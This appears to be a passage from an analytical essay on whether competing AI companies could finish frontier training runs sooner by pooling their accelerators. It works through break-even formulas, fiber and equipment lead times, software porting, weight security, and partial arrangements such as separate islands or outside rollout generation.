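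Let *r* be the share of reinforcement learning in a run's computing and *g* the share of generation within it. If outlying sites take over all the generation and keep up with the trainer, the run takes

*1 − r × g*

of the time the core would need alone. The table assumes that *g* is 80 percent and that the core alone would need 100 days.

| Share of reinforcement learning | Length of the run | Days the outlying sites are busy |
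|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 84 days | 4 |
| 50 percent | 60 days | 10 |
| 85 percent | 32 days | 17 |

To keep up, the outlying sites would need four times the core's generating speed. A core of 200,000 accelerators could therefore use 800,000 similar ones elsewhere, but only during reinforcement learning. In the middle row, those 800,000 would sit idle for 50 of the 60 days unless they generated synthetic data or served customers. Rivals could contribute chips this way with little more than a standard cloud connection. But the core's speed still determines most of the run's length unless reinforcement learning takes up most of the computing.

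## When would a merged run beat the largest firm training alone?

A merged run finishes first only if its extra speed saves more time than the partners spend preparing. Under plausible assumptions, a merged run that needs six months of preparation finishes first only if the largest firm would take more than a year alone, and frontier runs are usually much shorter than that.

### The break-even sum

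Let *f* be the largest firm's share of the pooled computing power, and *e* the merged run's efficiency relative to the firm's own run. If *e* is 0.8, each machine does 80 percent as much useful training as it would in the firm's run. The pool is 1/*f* times as large as the firm's fleet, so it trains *e/f* times as fast. The merged run is therefore faster only if

*e > f.*

Let *T* be the time the firm would need alone and *P* the preparation time. The merged run takes *P + T × f/e* in all, so it finishes earlier only if

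*T × (1 − f/e) > P.*

If *f* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.8, the merged run is twice as fast and saves half of *T*. If preparation takes six months, the merged run finishes first only if the firm would need more than 12 months alone. If the firm would need 100 days alone, the partners would have to be ready within 50 days.

An *f* of 0.4 fits the available estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's 4 million, and Meta's frontier lab perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million. If every firm committed the same fraction of its compute, the largest firm's share would be about 0.5 in a merged run by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about 0.3 in a merged run by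 all five.

The value of *e* is less certain because nobody has measured all the losses in one run. Nvidia lost 4 percent when training over 1,000 km. If each fault pauses training for 30 seconds, a million accelerators would spend about 11 percent less of their time training than 400,000 would. If mixing chips adds a 6 percent loss, *e* is 0.96 × 0.89 × 0.94, or 0.80.

Slow recovery from faults could push *e* below *f*. At Meta's failure rate, a million accelerators training in step would have a fault every 169 seconds. If each fault stopped all of them for more than two minutes, they would get less done than the largest firm's 400,000 alone. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, recovery took about three minutes.

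### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how many months the firm's own run would have to last for six months of preparation to pay off.

| Efficiency (*e*) | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 0.4 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 18 | 36 | never |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The break-even run is at least six months long for any *f* and *e*, because a firm that needs less time than that finishes before the merged run starts. Efficiency matters most when one firm dominates. Raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.95 shortens the break-even run by three months at *f* = 0.3 and by almost two years at *f* = 0.5.

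Each firm's share should reflect how fast its fleet trains the chosen model rather than its peak speed. Suppose the largest firm has 40 percent of the combined peak speed, but its partners' chips reach only three-quarters of the utilization that its own chips do. Its share of actual training speed is then 47 percent, and at *e* = 0.8 the break-even run lasts almost 15 months instead of 12.

A larger batch could lower *e* further. If the firm already trains at the critical batch size and the partners enlarge the batch in proportion to their machines, *e* can't exceed 0.57, even with no other losses. At that limit, the break-even run lasts 20 months. Keeping the original batch size would avoid this limit but require more frequent exchanges.

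This calculation also leaves out fleet growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If every partner's fleet quadruples each year and the run can use new machines immediately, the firm training alone would complete almost nine months' worth of work at its starting speed during the six months of preparation. The break-even run would then grow from 12 to 17 months' worth of work, which the expanding firm would finish in under 10 months.

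Firms' shares of computing power can also change as their fleets grow before the merged run begins. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. The third-quarter shipments exceeded OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

A firm that wants more speed can also rent a rival's machines. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Renting gives one company control of the software, which avoids much of the preparation that a merged run needs.

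### Connecting existing campuses

Jones writes in *Your AI Campus Has a Power Date. It Needs a Network Date* that a telecom company can start fiber service in roughly 90 days where fiber already reaches the site, while a new build can take up to two years. Jones sells such networks for Lightpath and so has an interest in early orders, but other evidence supports the two-year figure.

Even partners that find unused fiber need equipment to light it. Jones cites waits of more than 60 weeks for optical equipment from preferred makers and up to 60 weeks for cable. These waits are consistent with RETN's 12 to 15 months, though EconoTimes reports that some of RETN's orders take 18 months or longer. If *f* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.8 and the partners had to wait 15 months for equipment, merging would beat the largest firm training alone only for runs longer than two and a half years.

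Long-distance fiber cables may pass within tens of miles of a large AI campus, but the campus often lacks a connection to them and may also need a second, separate entrance for fiber. Cities were better supplied, at least in 2024, when Patel and colleagues wrote that most US metropolitan areas still had plenty of unlit fiber.

New long-distance routes take longer to build, and their timelines are less predictable. Jorgensen's *You Think Building Long-Haul Fiber Is Easy?* describes projects by the fiber company Zayo that needed hundreds of permits, including a nine-month review by the federal agency that manages public land. On the route from Denver to Salt Lake City, mudslides destroyed new fiber and delayed work by five months. In a progress report to a US government broadband program, Zayo (2026) says a railroad contract stalled for months and a land-use agreement was still pending, although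 neither significantly changed the overall schedule.

Companies are building more fiber capacity. Zayo planned in January 2025 to build 5,000 route miles by 2030, and within 18 months it had work under way on more than 15,000, including extra cable along existing routes. Microsoft delivered over 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in one year, but that may not be enough to join every large campus. Fiber builders usually count each strand separately, and a cable with 1,728 strands reaches 120,000 strand-miles in only 70 miles. Microsoft's AI network also includes some repurposed cables that the company had bought years before.

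### Code, data and weights

The partners can adapt their software while they wait for fiber, so when they can start depends on the slower task. No published source says how long it takes to port a frontier model to a second and third type of chip. Apple took years to develop its portable system, but AI agents have since made such work much faster. Six months is a reasonable assumption for experienced teams.

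Testing adds less time than debugging. A trial of 30,000 training steps, at 17.8 seconds each, would take about six days and give the partners a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps. But each serious fault could require another trial after the repair, and engineers can't predict how many they will find.

Moving training data is quick by comparison. The text in the earlier example would take nine hours over one 100-gigabit connection. Images and video take up more space, but even a hundred times as much data would take 37 days on that connection, or about 40 minutes on WhiteFiber's link. The partners could send it while they prepare everything else.

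Access to the model is harder to arrange. With data parallelism or islands, each partner's site holds all the model's weights. Anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for its training. The operators also need enough of the training code to find faults, and that code may contain methods a firm has spent years developing. A joint team could limit who sees which parts, but the weights would still be only as secure as the least secure site.

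One firm's preparations give a rough lower limit on how long this work would take. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The delay covers two tasks at one company, and some of the work may have started earlier. Rivals would have to agree on a standard and then bring every site up to it, which would probably take longer.

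Companies have some experience giving outsiders access. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators as part of a commitment to give them access like an employee's. Anthropic also rents machines from companies that develop competing models. But evaluators don't build rival models, and a company that rents out machines doesn't normally need to read its customer's training code.

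### Starting before everyone is ready

The break-even test assumes that the largest firm waits for its partners. It could instead start training alone and let them join when they are ready. It would then do *P* months of work at its own speed and the rest at the merged speed, for a total of

*P + (T − P) × f/e.*

This is shorter than *T* whenever the run outlasts the preparation and *e* exceeds *f*. A 12-month run with six months of preparation would finish after nine months instead of breaking even. A three-month run would still gain nothing.

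It is technically plausible for other firms to join after the largest has started training. Google has added islands partway through a run, and the best batch size seems to grow during training, so extra machines are more useful later. However, the firms would need to settle the model's design before training starts, including layer sizes that suit the chips of those joining later. The largest firm would also have to divide its engineers between the live run and the merger.

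### Three partial mergers

The partners could skip the slowest parts of the preparation. Suppose the largest firm uses Nvidia GPUs and has 40 percent of the combined computing power. A second firm using Nvidia GPUs has 20 percent, a firm using TPUs has 25 percent, and a firm using Trainium chips has 15 percent.

If only the two Nvidia firms merged their runs, they could train in step without porting the model or connecting different makers' libraries. That might raise *e* to 0.9. But the larger firm has 67 percent of this smaller pool, so the merged run would be only 1.35 times as fast as that firm training alone. The actual shares could be more favorable. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have about half of a pool with xAI and Meta. If all their chips were Nvidia's, that pool would train about 1.85 times as fast as OpenAI alone.

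**One island per chip type.** Slow links between the islands would be enough, but the two Nvidia firms would need fast fiber to form a single island, so they might start as two separate islands. Four islands would avoid shared pauses, but their quality penalty and losses from porting might reduce *e* to about 0.85. The model would then train 2.1 times as fast, if results from models of up to 72 billion parameters also hold for models with trillions of parameters.

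In one arrangement, the largest firm does all the pre-training, and the other firms generate rollouts during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up half the work and the extra machines double its speed, the whole run takes 75 percent as long as the firm would take alone, or 1.33 times the speed. If reinforcement learning makes up only a fifth of the work, the run takes 90 percent as long. The other firms can prepare during pre-training, so the largest firm never waits for them.

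The next table compares these options with a full merger in step. It assumes 12 months to obtain optical equipment, 3 months to connect sites that already have it, 6 months to port a model for training, and 3 months to prepare generators on ordinary cloud links. The tasks run in parallel. In every row except the last, the largest firm waits until its partners are ready.

| Arrangement | Speed compared with the firm alone | Shortest run that gains, equipment on order | Shortest run that gains, equipment ready |
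|---|---|---|---|
| All four firms in step | 2 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| Nvidia firms in step | 1.35 times | 46 months | 12 months |
| Four islands | 2.1 times | 11 months | 11 months |
| Core with outside rollouts | 1.33 times | 3 months | 3 months |

The Nvidia-only merger is the simplest way to train in step, but it has little advantage here because the second firm is small. Islands give the largest speedup and don't depend on scarce optical equipment. Outside rollouts give a smaller speedup but can help with runs of ordinary length. They also reveal less of the training code, although every site that generates rollouts still needs a copy of the weights.

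### Do frontier runs need a merger?

The strongest practical objection to a merged run is that one firm may already have more computing power than its best training run needs. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many models used "considerably less".

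An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. Meta's Prometheus, with the computing power of about 536,000 H100s, would take less than six days. A merged run could save a few days at most and would take months to prepare.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. If so, a firm might do best to use extra machines for thousands of small experiments, which need no gradient exchange between companies.

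Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without a larger pre-training run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the figures still support the arrangement with outside rollouts over a merger for pre-training.

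But Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and the largest could be exceptions. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov uses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0 and puts the pre-training planned for January at about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Both figures are an outsider's guesses. IT之家 also reports McCandlish's view that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research.

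Better algorithms can make large runs more attractive. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help more as training computation grows. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If gains keep growing this way, a firm that trains efficiently at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still have good reason to try 10<sup>28</sup>.

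The last table applies the test to larger runs. In it, the firm has the equivalent of a million H100s at 40 percent utilization, the merged run is twice as fast after six months of preparation, and neither fleet grows.

| Operations | Example | Firm alone | Merged run, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 3 days | 6 months |
| 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model | 43 days | 7 months |
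| 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Dense model with 5 trillion parameters | 87 days | 7 months |
| 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan | 4 years | 2.5 years |

Merging saves time only on the largest run, and no firm would keep its fleet the same size for four years. If every fleet quadrupled each year, the largest firm would finish that run alone in about 16 months, while the merged fleets would take 13.5 months, including six months of preparation. If preparation took a year, the merged run would finish slightly later than the firm's own. Epoch AI treats its plan as a stress test because it expects much of the computing power in such a fleet to go to rollouts and synthetic data instead.
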